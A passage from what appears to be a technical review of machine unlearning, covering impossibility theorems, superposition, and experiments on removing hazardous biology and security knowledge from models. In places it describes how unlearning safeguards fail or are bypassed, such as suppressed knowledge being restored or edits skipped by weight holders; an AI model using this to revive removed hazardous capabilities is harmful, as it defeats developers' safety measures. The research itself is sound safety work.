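A failed attempt at recovery is much weaker evidence, since a better program may exist. No general method can rule this out, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Grünwald and Vitányi's proof resembles the paradox of "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", a phrase that itself describes the number in under twenty words. Suppose a program could calculate K for every string. Then another program could go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. If the search program took 1,000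 bits, plus about 27 to encode the number 10,000, then about 1,027 bits would describe a string that needs at least 10,000. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate K for every string.

A computer can approach K from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest one that has printed the string so far. Its length eventually equals K, but in general nobody can tell when.

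Gregory Chaitin proved that for any fixed system of mathematical axioms, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, and Goldblum and colleagues conclude that large Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to verify. The same reasoning applies when the program is given a model M, so nobody can prove, by examining M's weights, that recovering a particular 10,000-bit key from M takes close to 10,000 bits.

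A model's training history can provide assurance that the key is absent, which its weights can't. If a developer trains a model from scratch and the key was never in the data, the key is independent of the weights. The chance that fewer than 9,980 bits would be enough to recover it is then less than one in a million. This reasoning doesn't apply to an unlearned model, because training on the key has already influenced its weights.

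Uncomputability makes the verification claim true in its strictest form, but that form may be stricter than necessary. A developer worried about real attackers needs to exclude only programs that finish within some time limit, and a computer could in principle run every program of up to 500 bits for that long. In practice, there are too many to test, around 2^500. Xu and Strohmer define a weaker, statistical standard that an auditor can check using only the released model and the original data, without a retrained model for comparison. Passing such an audit limits what the audited outputs reveal about the removed data, but the weights could still hold information that those outputs do not reveal.

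## What the mathematical impossibility results for unlearning prove

A network's weights can keep information that its outputs no longer reveal. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits and has to forget the digit 9. Deleting the output for 9 would make the network label every 9 at random as one of the other digits, but its earlier layers might still recognise a 9. The paper therefore requires the cleaned weights to be indistinguishable, under any function, from those of a network trained without the 9s. It also derives an upper limit on how much information about the deleted data remains in the weights.

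An upper limit of this kind can show that removal has worked. More recent theorems instead give lower limits on the damage removal does or the information it requires.

### Overlapping concepts in image generators

*You Can't Have It Both Ways*, from September 2026, concerns models that turn a text prompt into a picture. Suppose a developer wants such a model to stop drawing horses. For each prompt, the researchers record the activations of one layer halfway through the drawing process, which gives a point in that layer's activation space. The points for all prompts that produce a horse make up the horse region, slightly enlarged so that it has a volume. Every other concept has its own region. The theorem is

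γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where

- κ is the share of the horse region's volume that overlaps with the regions of other concepts,
- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws a horse,
- L is the most that the probability of drawing a horse can change when the activations move by one unit,
- γ is the average distance that the activations move on prompts for other concepts.

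For a prompt that made the original model draw a horse, the edit lowers the probability of a horse to at most ε, a drop of at least 1 − ε. Moving the activations by one unit changes this probability by at most L, so the edit must move them by at least (1 − ε)/L. Some prompts for donkeys or zebras have activations inside the horse region, and the proof assumes that these activations move just as far. If such prompts make up at least a share κ of all prompts for other concepts, the average movement across prompts for other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

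The researchers compared pairs of prompts in the unedited model and found that moving the activations by one unit never changed the probability of drawing the target by more than about 0.174. If the edited model may draw the target at most 5 percent of the time, the target's activations must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5 units. The estimated overlap κ is 0.81 for horses, so activations for other concepts must move by at least 4.4 units on average. For castles, with an estimated overlap of 0.27, the minimum is 1.5 units.

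However, activations can move without any damage to the pictures. The theorem covers any model, however it was produced, including one retrained without horses. Such a model might draw donkeys perfectly, yet donkeys would count as damaged by this measure, because separate training runs give different activations for the same prompt. Even swapping two units in a layer, together with their connecting weights, moves an activation of (3, 1) to (1, 3), a distance of about 2.8, while every picture stays exactly the same. The result therefore depends on treating closeness to the old activations as preservation. Measuring picture quality instead would not fix the proof, because L is the most that a unit of movement can change a picture, and the proof gives no minimum.

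A model can also stop drawing horses without any movement at the chosen layer, such as when a developer adds a filter that blanks out finished pictures of horses. The theorem excludes such edits by assuming that L also holds between the old model and the new one, but the researchers estimated L only within the old model. One of their reported results seems to conflict with this assumption, because a method called SEOT removed 98 percent of castles with no measurable movement at a layer they examined.

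The step from the horse region to other concepts also has a gap. The proof requires the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the horse region, but the overlap of 0.81 is a share of the horse region itself. Of the 65 concepts studied, seven overlap substantially with horses. If only those seven overlap, at most 7 of the other 64 concepts, or 11 percent, can have prompts in the horse region, and the minimum average movement falls from 4.4 units to at most 0.6. Averaging over only the seven neighbours would avoid this drop, but the proof would still have to show that 81 percent of their prompts fall in the horse region.

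Finally, the proof assumes that prompts with similar activations move by similar amounts. *SCOPE* (2026) shows why this assumption matters. It proves a related limit for classifiers, under which an edit that removes the same directions from every input must harm the retained classes if they use those directions. An edit can avoid this limit by first checking whether an input belongs to an unwanted class. It then disturbs harmless inputs only about as often as the check wrongly flags them, but it may suppress the knowledge without removing it.

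### The thirteen-method test

The experiments in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* are more informative about damage than the theorem, because they examine the generated pictures. The team applied thirteen unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, targeting dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, and used a classifier to label the pictures. Direct prompts named the target, while indirect ones only hinted at it, as in "a jockey at the racetrack". Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on pictures of related concepts, as a percentage of its accuracy on the original model's pictures. The table gives averages over the five targets for five of the methods.

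| Method | Direct prompts that no longer give the target | Indirect prompts that still give it | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method averaged both more than 90 percent on direct prompts and more than 80 percent on neighbours. STEREO, which searches for inputs that bring the target back and then suppresses those too, did the most harm. Its neighbour preservation was 1.81 percent for dogs, which have the highest overlap at 0.89, and 31.96 percent for castles.

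Some of the measured conflict comes from contradictory requests, which no arrangement of the weights could satisfy. The neighbours for dogs were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, and a model that can't draw a dog can't draw a labrador either, so the result for dogs is less alarming than it looks. Horses have the same problem, since mares alone cover 78 percent of the horse region, compared with 41 percent for donkeys and 30 percent for zebras.

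The choice of method affects how much removing a concept damages its neighbours. In the tests on castles, AdvUnlearn removed every castle on direct prompts and kept 83.10 percent of neighbour accuracy, while SEOT removed 98 percent and kept 98.21 percent. The only other such success among the results for individual concepts was for snakes, which had the second-lowest overlap of the ten concepts tested. The team then tried four of the methods on snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. Average neighbour preservation fell steadily as overlap rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent.

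Support for the exact formula is weaker. The researchers measured how far STEREO moved the activations for neighbours, and calculated the value of L at which the bound would hold with equality. This value was nearly the same for all five main targets, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. (These values are much smaller than 0.174 because the distances here are not averaged over the picture.) But the calculation combined overlaps from one layer with distances from another. With the overlaps reported for the same layer as the distances, L ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, so the values no longer agree.

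Overlap also depends on the model. The overlap for castles was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 but 0.72 in its successor, SDXL. In language models, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* likewise found that the same unlearning request did less harm in less entangled models. A large overlap is thus a reason to expect damage when editing that network, but it doesn't imply that every network must have a large overlap.

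### Unlearning without the training data

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, from October 2026, studies a different obstacle, which developers face when they have only the trained model and the forget set. Unlearning succeeds in this setting if the resulting model is close to a retrained one.

Suppose a learning algorithm takes the results of a drug trial and outputs only the lowest dose that worked. If the successful doses are 3, 5 and 9 milligrams in one dataset and 3, 8 and 9 in another, it outputs 3 for both. Then the patient who took 3 milligrams asks for their record to be deleted. Retraining would give 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, but an unlearning program that receives only the number 3 and the deleted record has the same input in both cases, so it can't determine which answer is right. A set of datasets that give the same model, but would give different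 models after a shared record is deleted, is called a shared-deletion example.

The theorem uses such examples to limit how closely any forget-only program can match retraining. The program may add random noise to its answers, but it must stay useful when nobody has asked for a deletion. Suppose the retrained program's answer is within 1 milligram of the right dose 99 percent of the time. No answer is within 1 milligram of both 5 and 8, so for at least one dataset the forget-only program misses at least half the time. Retraining misses 1 percent of the time, so a miss is at least 50 times as likely with the forget-only program. In its strictest form, the theorem's measure of mismatch, ε, is the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio. A perfect match has an ε of 0, and here ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9.

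The situation is worse for some learners, such as the hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Deleting one record can move its solution arbitrarily far, so no useful forget-only program can guarantee any fixed ε for all datasets, even if each person deletes only one record.

The limit does not apply to a learner that stores its whole dataset inside the model. It would produce different models for the two drug trials, so the unlearning program could read out the records, drop the unwanted one and retrain. Whether forget-only unlearning is possible therefore depends on what information the learner discards, and no theorem can rule it out for every learner.

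The paper also calculates how much information about its data a model must keep to delete records exactly. Suppose ordinary training keeps only the lowest successful dose, which carries 10 bits of information about the dataset. To handle every request for exact deletion of up to 100 records, the model must keep at least 1,000 bits, because suitably chosen requests would reveal 100 hidden 10-bit doses. In another example, a standard method of fitting a linear formula gives coefficients of zero for every dataset in a certain family. The coefficients hold no information about which of these datasets produced them, but exact deletion of single records would require keeping about a fifth of a bit for every record in the dataset.

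The difficulty is that the model no longer has enough information about the data to be retained. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about compression, which is that the unwanted data share storage with everything else. Large language models memorise some of their training data, and the paper leaves open whether an unlearning program could use it. The limit does not apply to a developer who still has the data to be retained. It also matters less for dangerous capabilities, since someone removing a weapons skill can accept any safe and useful model, even if it differs from the one retraining would have produced.

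### Keeping notes for later deletions

Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, let the developer write notes during training and ask how long the notes must be. Their task is simpler than training a model. After some records are deleted, the program only has to determine whether any rule in a given class fits all the remaining records. With n records, the number of bits in the notes must be at least on the order of n or the eluder dimension of the class, whichever is smaller.

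The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the outputs for the earlier ones never determine the output for the next. Suppose exactly one of ten boxes contains a prize, and someone opens them one at a time. If every box they open is empty, they can't be sure what the next one contains until only one is left, so the eluder dimension is nine. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) gives a version for classes of functions with numerical outputs, in which a new input counts as undetermined if some function in the class is small on all the earlier inputs taken together but large on the new one.

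The same boxes show why deletion needs notes. Suppose the dataset has one or two records for each box, all saying that the box is empty. No rule fits, because one box must contain the prize. Then someone deletes one record for box 4. If it was the only record for that box, the prize could be there, so a rule fits and the right answer becomes yes. If there was a second record, the answer is still no. The answer therefore reveals how many records box 4 had. Since the deleted record could be for any box, the notes must distinguish all 2^10 possible patterns of one and two records, which takes at least 10 bits. This adapts a proof in *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023), which uses a similar dataset but requires the program to return a rule instead of answering yes or no.

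Deletion can require far more memory than learning. A threshold rule labels every value above some cut-off as positive. As new data arrive, a learner can keep track of every threshold rule that still fits by storing only two records. If it must also handle deletions, the information it stores must grow in proportion to the number of records.

A developer can always get around this limit by storing the whole dataset. Alternatively, each person in the dataset can keep a small ticket and hand it in with a deletion request. In the box example, a ticket could state how many records the box had at the start, so the developer would need hardly any notes. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that tickets greatly reduce the storage for some classes of rules but not for all. Allowing only a few deletions can also reduce storage. To prepare for one deletion, a developer can list the records whose removal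 would change the answer from no to yes, and for many classes this list is short.

The bound therefore concerns storage, and a developer who keeps the data can still delete anything by retraining. Developers of language models can usually afford the storage, but the computing needed to retrain is a problem for them.

Even a developer with the full dataset can't always do better than retraining, though. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, study models whose loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Apart from factors that depend on the problem, the smallest error that any method can guarantee after deleting m of n records is about

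1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d + 2)),

where d is the number of parameters and ε again measures how far the result may differ from a model that never had the records. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the penalty for deletion. With 10,000 records and 1,000 deletions, these are 0.0001 and 0.01 when ε is 0, which is what retraining achieves. With 1,000 parameters, raising ε to 1 reduces the penalty by only 0.2 percent. A method can be much more accurate than retraining only if ε is far larger than the number of parameters, and such a guarantee promises almost nothing.

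This result shows that removing data can make a model worse even when no knowledge is entangled, because the data were useful. It is about accuracy, and does not show that removal must take as much computing as retraining. It also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have.

### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

If a developer fine-tunes a model on a secret and keeps the earlier weights, restoring those weights removes the secret without losing anything the earlier model knew. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) contrasts this with removing knowledge that a model acquired in its original training. It proves that, under certain assumptions, such a removal must damage some of the model's other knowledge.

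The theorem shows that removing fine-tuned knowledge loses nothing compared with the model before fine-tuning, so anything else that the fine-tuning taught doesn't count as a loss. If the same run also taught the model to be a good assistant, going back to the earlier model would remove that as well.

For pretrained knowledge, let g be the amount by which the model's score on the unwanted subject has to fall. The loss on retained subjects is then at least

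μg²/(2K²) − sg/K.

Here K is the most that the unwanted score can change when the weights move by one unit, so the weights have to move by at least g/K. The steepest rate at which the retained score could initially improve is s, and μ measures how strongly that score bends downwards as the weights move. Suppose the unwanted score has to fall by 10 points and K is 5. The weights must then move by at least 10/5 = 2 units. If μ is 2, the bending over that distance lowers the retained score by at least ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 points, and if s is 0.5, the initial slope can raise it by at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. The retained score therefore falls by at least 3 points.

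The weak point is the assumption about bending, which has to hold for every small change to the weights. Multiplying all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 1.01 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1.01 leaves every output the same. But if the retained score is at its best, so that s is 0, the assumption implies that this change must lower the score, which is impossible. The theorem might still hold if the assumption were limited to changes that lower the unwanted score, but that would come close to assuming the conclusion that every way of removing the knowledge harms something else. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and present the bound as conditional. The bound also covers only weights near the original ones, so it may not apply to a retrained model.

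Their experiments support a more modest difference between the two kinds of knowledge. In two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, they compared unlearning real faces and landmarks with unlearning invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under one common unlearning method, scores on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while scores on the real ones fell much more slowly. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight methods, some of which barely worked or ruined the model. Tests on fictitious people, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look easier than it is.

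The same experiments count against the theorem's other main assumption, that the model starts out close to its best on what it should retain. GADiff, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, had the best overall balance on LLaVA. It cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the unwanted subjects from 74.9 to 4.3 percent. Its effect on retained subjects depended on how the researchers measured it. Accuracy fell from 72.3 to 48.5 percent on the same kind of multiple-choice questions but rose from 40.4 to 54.6 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions. Four of the six scores on retained subjects went up, perhaps partly because the model had learned the expected form of the answers.

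Some apparent removals also left most of the knowledge accessible. After RMU, Qwen3-VL answered only 2.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when it had to recognise an unwanted subject in a picture, but 83.9 percent when the question named the subject. RMU had cut the link between the picture and the knowledge.

### How the theorems bear on the four claims

None of these theorems proves the existence claim or the verification claim. Those that use a retrained model as the standard assume that suitable weights exist. The theorem about image generators covers every possible model, but it rules out such weights only because it counts harmless changes in the activations as damage.

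| Theorem | Claim it supports | Assumption most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| *You Can't Have It Both Ways* | Damage, measured as movement of activations | Moving away from the old activations harms the model |
| *SCOPE* | Damage, for edits that treat every input alike | The edit can't depend on the input |
| *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* | Cost, in information the model must keep | The developer no longer has the retained data |
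| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Cost, in storage | The notes must prepare for any number of deletions |
| Regehr and colleagues | Damage, from losing useful data | The loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum |
| Chew and colleagues | Damage, for pretrained knowledge | Every small change to the weights bends the retained score downwards |

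## Whether overlapping features force collateral damage

The theorem about horses assumes that concepts occupy overlapping regions of a layer, so that moving one concept's activations disturbs others. Superposition is a reason to expect this overlap in most layers. Whether the overlap makes damage unavoidable depends on how the layer stores its features and on the kind of edit.

### Storing and computing with shared directions

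In the simplest case of overlap, two features share one dimension. Suppose a layer's only activation is h = a − b, where a is 1 if feature A is present and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for feature B. The next layer reads A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, h is 1 for A or −1 for B, so that feature's reading is 1 and the other's is 0. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h and both readings are then 0. Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs like this one in small networks they trained.

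*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the error is when two features, A and B, share one dimension. If each feature appears independently in 1 percent of inputs, both appear in one input out of 10,000, and the average squared error is 0.0002. Reserving the dimension for A and ignoring B would give an error of 0.01, fifty times as large. The paper also shows that the ReLU is essential, because the best linear readout leaves half the variation in each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. A linear classifier's failure to find a feature in an unlearned model is therefore weak evidence that the feature is gone.

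The number of features that fit in a layer depends mostly on how many are present at once. If at most k of d possible features are present, a single linear readout needs a width that grows roughly as k² log d. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs only about k log(d/k). Both widths grow with the logarithm of d, so for a fixed k, doubling the width roughly squares the number of features that fit.

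A network needs far more neurons to compute new features than to store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that must output m new features, each of which is true when a particular pair of input features is present. An architecture that can produce these outputs in any of their m! orders needs different weights for each order, so the weights must hold at least log2(m!) bits. For a million outputs, this is about 18 million bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, the network can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that make some mistakes and describe a network that comes close to it. Shi and colleagues compare this network with a construction by Hänni and colleagues that needs fewer neurons to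 compute every pair from a fixed set of inputs. The two results are compatible because a network built for one fixed task doesn't need different weights for every possible order of outputs.

Adler and Shavit do not discuss unlearning, but their setting counts against the existence claim. An architecture that can compute any list of a million pairs can compute the same list with a harmless pair in place of the hazardous one. The bound limits how much the weights can hold, and removing something leaves less to store.

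How much a trained network shares computations can depend on the choice of loss. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim on networks with 50 neurons that had to apply the ReLU separately to 100 inputs. Networks trained on squared error handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. In networks trained on the fourth power of the error, each input used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, so switching off the neurons for one input would affect dozens of others.

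### The geometry of deleting one direction

The simplest way to delete feature B from a layer is to remove each activation's component along B's direction. If another feature, A, has cosine similarity ρ with B, this edit shortens A to √(1 − ρ²) of its original length.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) calculate in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that a linear map that deletes B and leaves A unchanged must stretch some direction by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). Suppose B points along (1, 0) and A along (0.6, 0.8), so that ρ is 0.6. The map sends (1, 0) to zero, so it must produce all of A from A's component of 0.8 along the second axis. It therefore sends (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8)/0.8 = (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25. The map also stretches noise and other features along that direction.

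| Cosine between A and B | Length of A after deleting B's direction | Least stretch needed to keep A intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |
| −1 | 0 | Impossible |

A developer who limits the stretch must accept some error instead. If the cosine between A and B is 0.99 and no stretching is allowed, deleting B completely moves A by at least 86 percent of A's length.

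For most pairs of features, though, the overlap may have only a tiny effect. A layer of 4,096 dimensions can hold many features with overlaps of around 1/64, and at that overlap the stretch is about 1.0001.

Keeping every other feature intact is much harder than keeping one. The three arrows in the triangle described earlier add up to zero, so the third is minus the sum of the first two. A linear map that leaves the first two exactly unchanged must also leave the third unchanged, so it cannot remove it. The same limit applies whenever the retained directions together span the layer, as they generally do under superposition, when features outnumber dimensions.

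A non-linear edit can avoid this limit. In the one-dimensional example, replacing h with ReLU(h) makes B's reading 0 for every input and leaves A's reading unchanged, even though the two directions are opposite. The edit may count as suppression, because it hides B from later layers but leaves the earlier weights that detect it in place.

### Silencing an output in a small network

Samanta and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each had 16 input features and a four-dimensional hidden layer, where the researchers gave A and B opposite directions. Each feature appeared in a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others. The table gives averages over 30 networks. The detection score is the probability that B's output is higher for an input that contains B than for one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

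| Edit | Detection of B | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE, a standard method of linear erasure | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train B's output towards zero, with the hidden layer fixed | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Deleting the shared direction more than doubled the error on A. Training B's output towards zero did not harm A, but it left B's signal in the hidden layer. In a larger set of 100 such networks, the researchers restored one number, the constant added to B's output before the ReLU, and detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was only partial, since the repaired output caught 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained B at a threshold that gave about 1 percent false alarms. The repair also required a copy of the old constant, which an outside attacker might not have.

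The result changed when training could alter the hidden layer too. B's arrow shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the constant no longer helped. A linear classifier could barely detect B in the hidden layer, but a more flexible one based on decision trees still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression, so B was still present. It was faint enough that adding a little noise to the activations brought the score down to chance.

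B's arrow shrank because its signal interfered with the features the network was supposed to keep. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, the arrow still shrank to 0.0025. When they left B out of the inputs, it caused no interference and its arrow kept its full length. Suppression with a trainable hidden layer made room in the crowded layer for the retained features, leaving their error at 0.0152, slightly below the 0.0165 of networks that had continued ordinary training.

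This result depends on B being independent of the other features, but hazardous biology helps a language model predict ordinary biology, so training on ordinary biology might preserve the hazardous knowledge. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training on a second task disturbs features learned for a first. In its simplified model, features that never appear in the second task receive no gradient, so they survive even if their directions overlap with those of features that do appear, though weight decay can still make them fade. The worst damage comes when both tasks use the same features in conflicting ways. This suggests that unlearning most harms knowledge whose features are active on the forget set.

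### Varying entanglement in a language model

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* found that removing concepts with more overlap caused more damage, but those concepts may also have differed in other ways. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* avoids this problem by removing the same subject from models with different amounts of entanglement. Evžen Wybitul and two co-workers trained six models with 254 million parameters on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They started with ordinary training and used selective gradient masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the steps, depending on the model. They did not delete the reserved weights afterwards, because they used masking only to vary the entanglement.

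The researchers took 1,024 passages on each group of subjects and averaged the final layer's activations over each passage. By three standard measures of the distance between two sets of points, the activations for biology moved away from those for the other subjects as masking increased. The largest change came between 40 and 60 percent masking.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization, and RMU. The first raises the loss on biology, especially for the tokens the model predicts most confidently. The second trains on the retained text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The team tried four to six settings of each method with five random seeds, and compared the damage once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

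| Method | Damage to retained subjects in the least entangled models | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error bars | Slightly lower, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The baseline is the model with no masking. Performance did not follow the order of entanglement perfectly, since under RMU the model with 20 percent masking did about as well as the least entangled models.

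This is the best direct evidence that entanglement contributes to damage, but masking also concentrates biology in a few weights, and part of the benefit could come from that rather than from separating biology from other subjects. The fully masked model had probably also learned less biology to begin with, as Shilov and colleagues found with the same reserved weights. Measuring each model against its own starting loss only partly corrects for this. The models were small, and the experiment covered one broad subject and did not test relearning.

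The choice of method affected the amount of damage more than entanglement did. RMU caused about a hundredth of the damage that weight divergence regularization did, whereas entanglement changed the damage by a factor of four at most. RMU may do so little damage partly because it hides knowledge instead of removing it. A relearning test could have helped to check this.

### Predicting what survives and what gets damaged

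If entanglement makes removal harder, the best-connected facts should survive unlearning most often. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* with a framework they call SKEB. They built one network of links between characters, places and events that appear together in the Harry Potter books, and another from Wikipedia articles on United States senators. A question scores higher if it names more entities, especially ones close to the central figures. They then applied two unlearning methods to four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters.

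Before unlearning, the models answered highly connected questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The first method, which trains the model to give generic continuations, weakened these correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second method, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on retained text, reversed them to between −0.14 and −0.25, so the best-connected facts were the most likely to be lost. Shah and colleagues suggest that each step of gradient ascent on the forget set disturbs the same shared weights, so the damage builds up in the facts that depend on them most.

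They also rewrote questions to name more or fewer entities without changing what was asked. Naming more entities raised the share of correct answers from 11 to 69 percent under the first method and lowered it from 13 to 4 percent under the second. They take this as evidence that entanglement is the cause. But extra names give the model extra clues, and the score measures the wording of a question, not anything inside the model. Another result also fits their explanation poorly. Questions framed as coming from an authority had the highest average scores, yet they increased correct answers under gradient ascent in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The study provides better evidence that the effect of connections depends on the method than that overlapping features explain the effect.

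In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone could damage a model's knowledge of one entity by requesting the removal of others that overlap with it. They counted two entities as overlapping if their activations, after a correction for directions common to all entities, had a cosine of at least 0.9 in some layer. Across two models and three kinds of knowledge, such requests lowered the average score on the target, whose removal was not requested, by 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.052 for the same number of randomly chosen removals. After one attack, a model asked what Nintendo was replied by repeating the word "known".

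The overlapping entities often had little obvious connection to the target. Spelling overlap between their names averaged 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, although their meanings were moderately similar. In the small autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues, opposite pairs formed in 13 of 240 runs when A and B could appear together freely, and in 116 of 240 when they never did. Networks may thus tend to put features on the same axis because they rarely appear together, so a developer who checks only closely related subjects could miss some of the damage.

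The attack figures are for a bad case, because the researchers searched up to 100,000 entities for the closest overlaps. They also matched the random requests to the attack requests in number but not in how thoroughly the model forgot them, which could exaggerate the difference.

Their defence uses the overlap measure to find which protected entities an unlearning request puts at risk. After the unlearning, it trains the model on correct answers about those entities and pushes the activations of the removed entities away from those of the protected ones. It also removes any part of each update that would help restore the removed entities. The average scores for Llama 3.1 8B over six tests were as follows:

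| Entities | Before | After unlearning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, never requested | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Requested for removal | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unrelated | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The repair restored about 85 percent of what the protected entities had lost, but it also brought back about 40 percent of what the model was supposed to forget. On one measure, the overlap between the two groups fell from 0.26 in the original model to 0.03. So a developer can reduce entanglement in a trained model, but Li and colleagues have not yet done so without reviving some of the removed knowledge.

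### Removal through sparse autoencoders

A more precise approach is to identify individual features before removing any. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A developer can look for directions that respond to hazardous text and subtract their contribution only when they are active. This edit is non-linear, so the limits on linear maps do not apply.

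*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses these dictionaries to guide the removal of computer-security knowledge, and checks for damage to truthfulness, mathematics and general knowledge. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the idea to robots, identifying some features to forget and others to retain, because changing one behaviour can disrupt several closely linked skills. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares a model's sparse features before and after RMU to predict side effects.

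Targeted edits to activations can appear to cause little collateral damage. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a related method that redirects activations as the model runs. The method cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, close to guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90 to 58.05. But the method does not change the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the edit.

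Sparse autoencoders also give an imperfect list of features. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B in which one entry responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate entry responded to that word instead. Deleting the general entry would have left "short" unaffected. Dictionaries can also split one feature among many entries. In GPT-2 small, information about a name's position was spread over at least ten. A developer who deletes too few entries leaves some of the knowledge in the model, but deleting more risks removing something harmless.

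The dictionary does not capture all of a layer's activity. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted a curve to the share of variation in activations that dictionaries of different sizes left unexplained. The curve levelled off at about 19 percent as dictionary size increased, though that figure extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. Nobody knows how much hazardous knowledge the unexplained part contains.

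### A strict limit or a graded cost

When a network stores features in superposition, removing one can damage others to varying degrees. This damage is unavoidable only for exact linear edits of a fixed layer, and a developer can use non-linear edits or retrain the layer instead. For edits that only delete directions, the amount of damage depends mainly on how the overlap is distributed.

The bounds that Shi and colleagues review make it possible to estimate this damage. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 40,960 features as evenly as possible. The squared overlaps of one feature with all the others then add up to 40,960/4,096 − 1 = 9. Deleting that feature's direction removes an average of 9/40,959, or about 0.02 percent, of each other feature's squared length. But nearly all of that total could come from eleven close neighbours that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the deleted feature.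 Deleting the direction would then remove 81 percent of each neighbour's squared length and leave the other features almost unchanged.

A hazardous subject probably involves many features. Deleting 410 directions from the evenly arranged layer would remove about 9 percent of the squared length of every remaining feature. Removing a broader subject therefore does more damage, even if none of the remaining features are close to the deleted ones. Length is only a rough guide to performance, since later layers may still work with a weaker signal or adjust to it after further training.

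The choice of method can change how much general performance a model loses, even when the model and the knowledge being removed stay the same. *SAUL* (2026) compares four methods on Zephyr-7B, all tuned to bring accuracy on WMDP's biology and computer-security questions down to about 25 percent. MMLU scores were between 53.5 and 54.2 percent with three of the methods, but 41.4 percent with the fourth, which is designed to resist relearning.

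## Why edits to single facts have side effects

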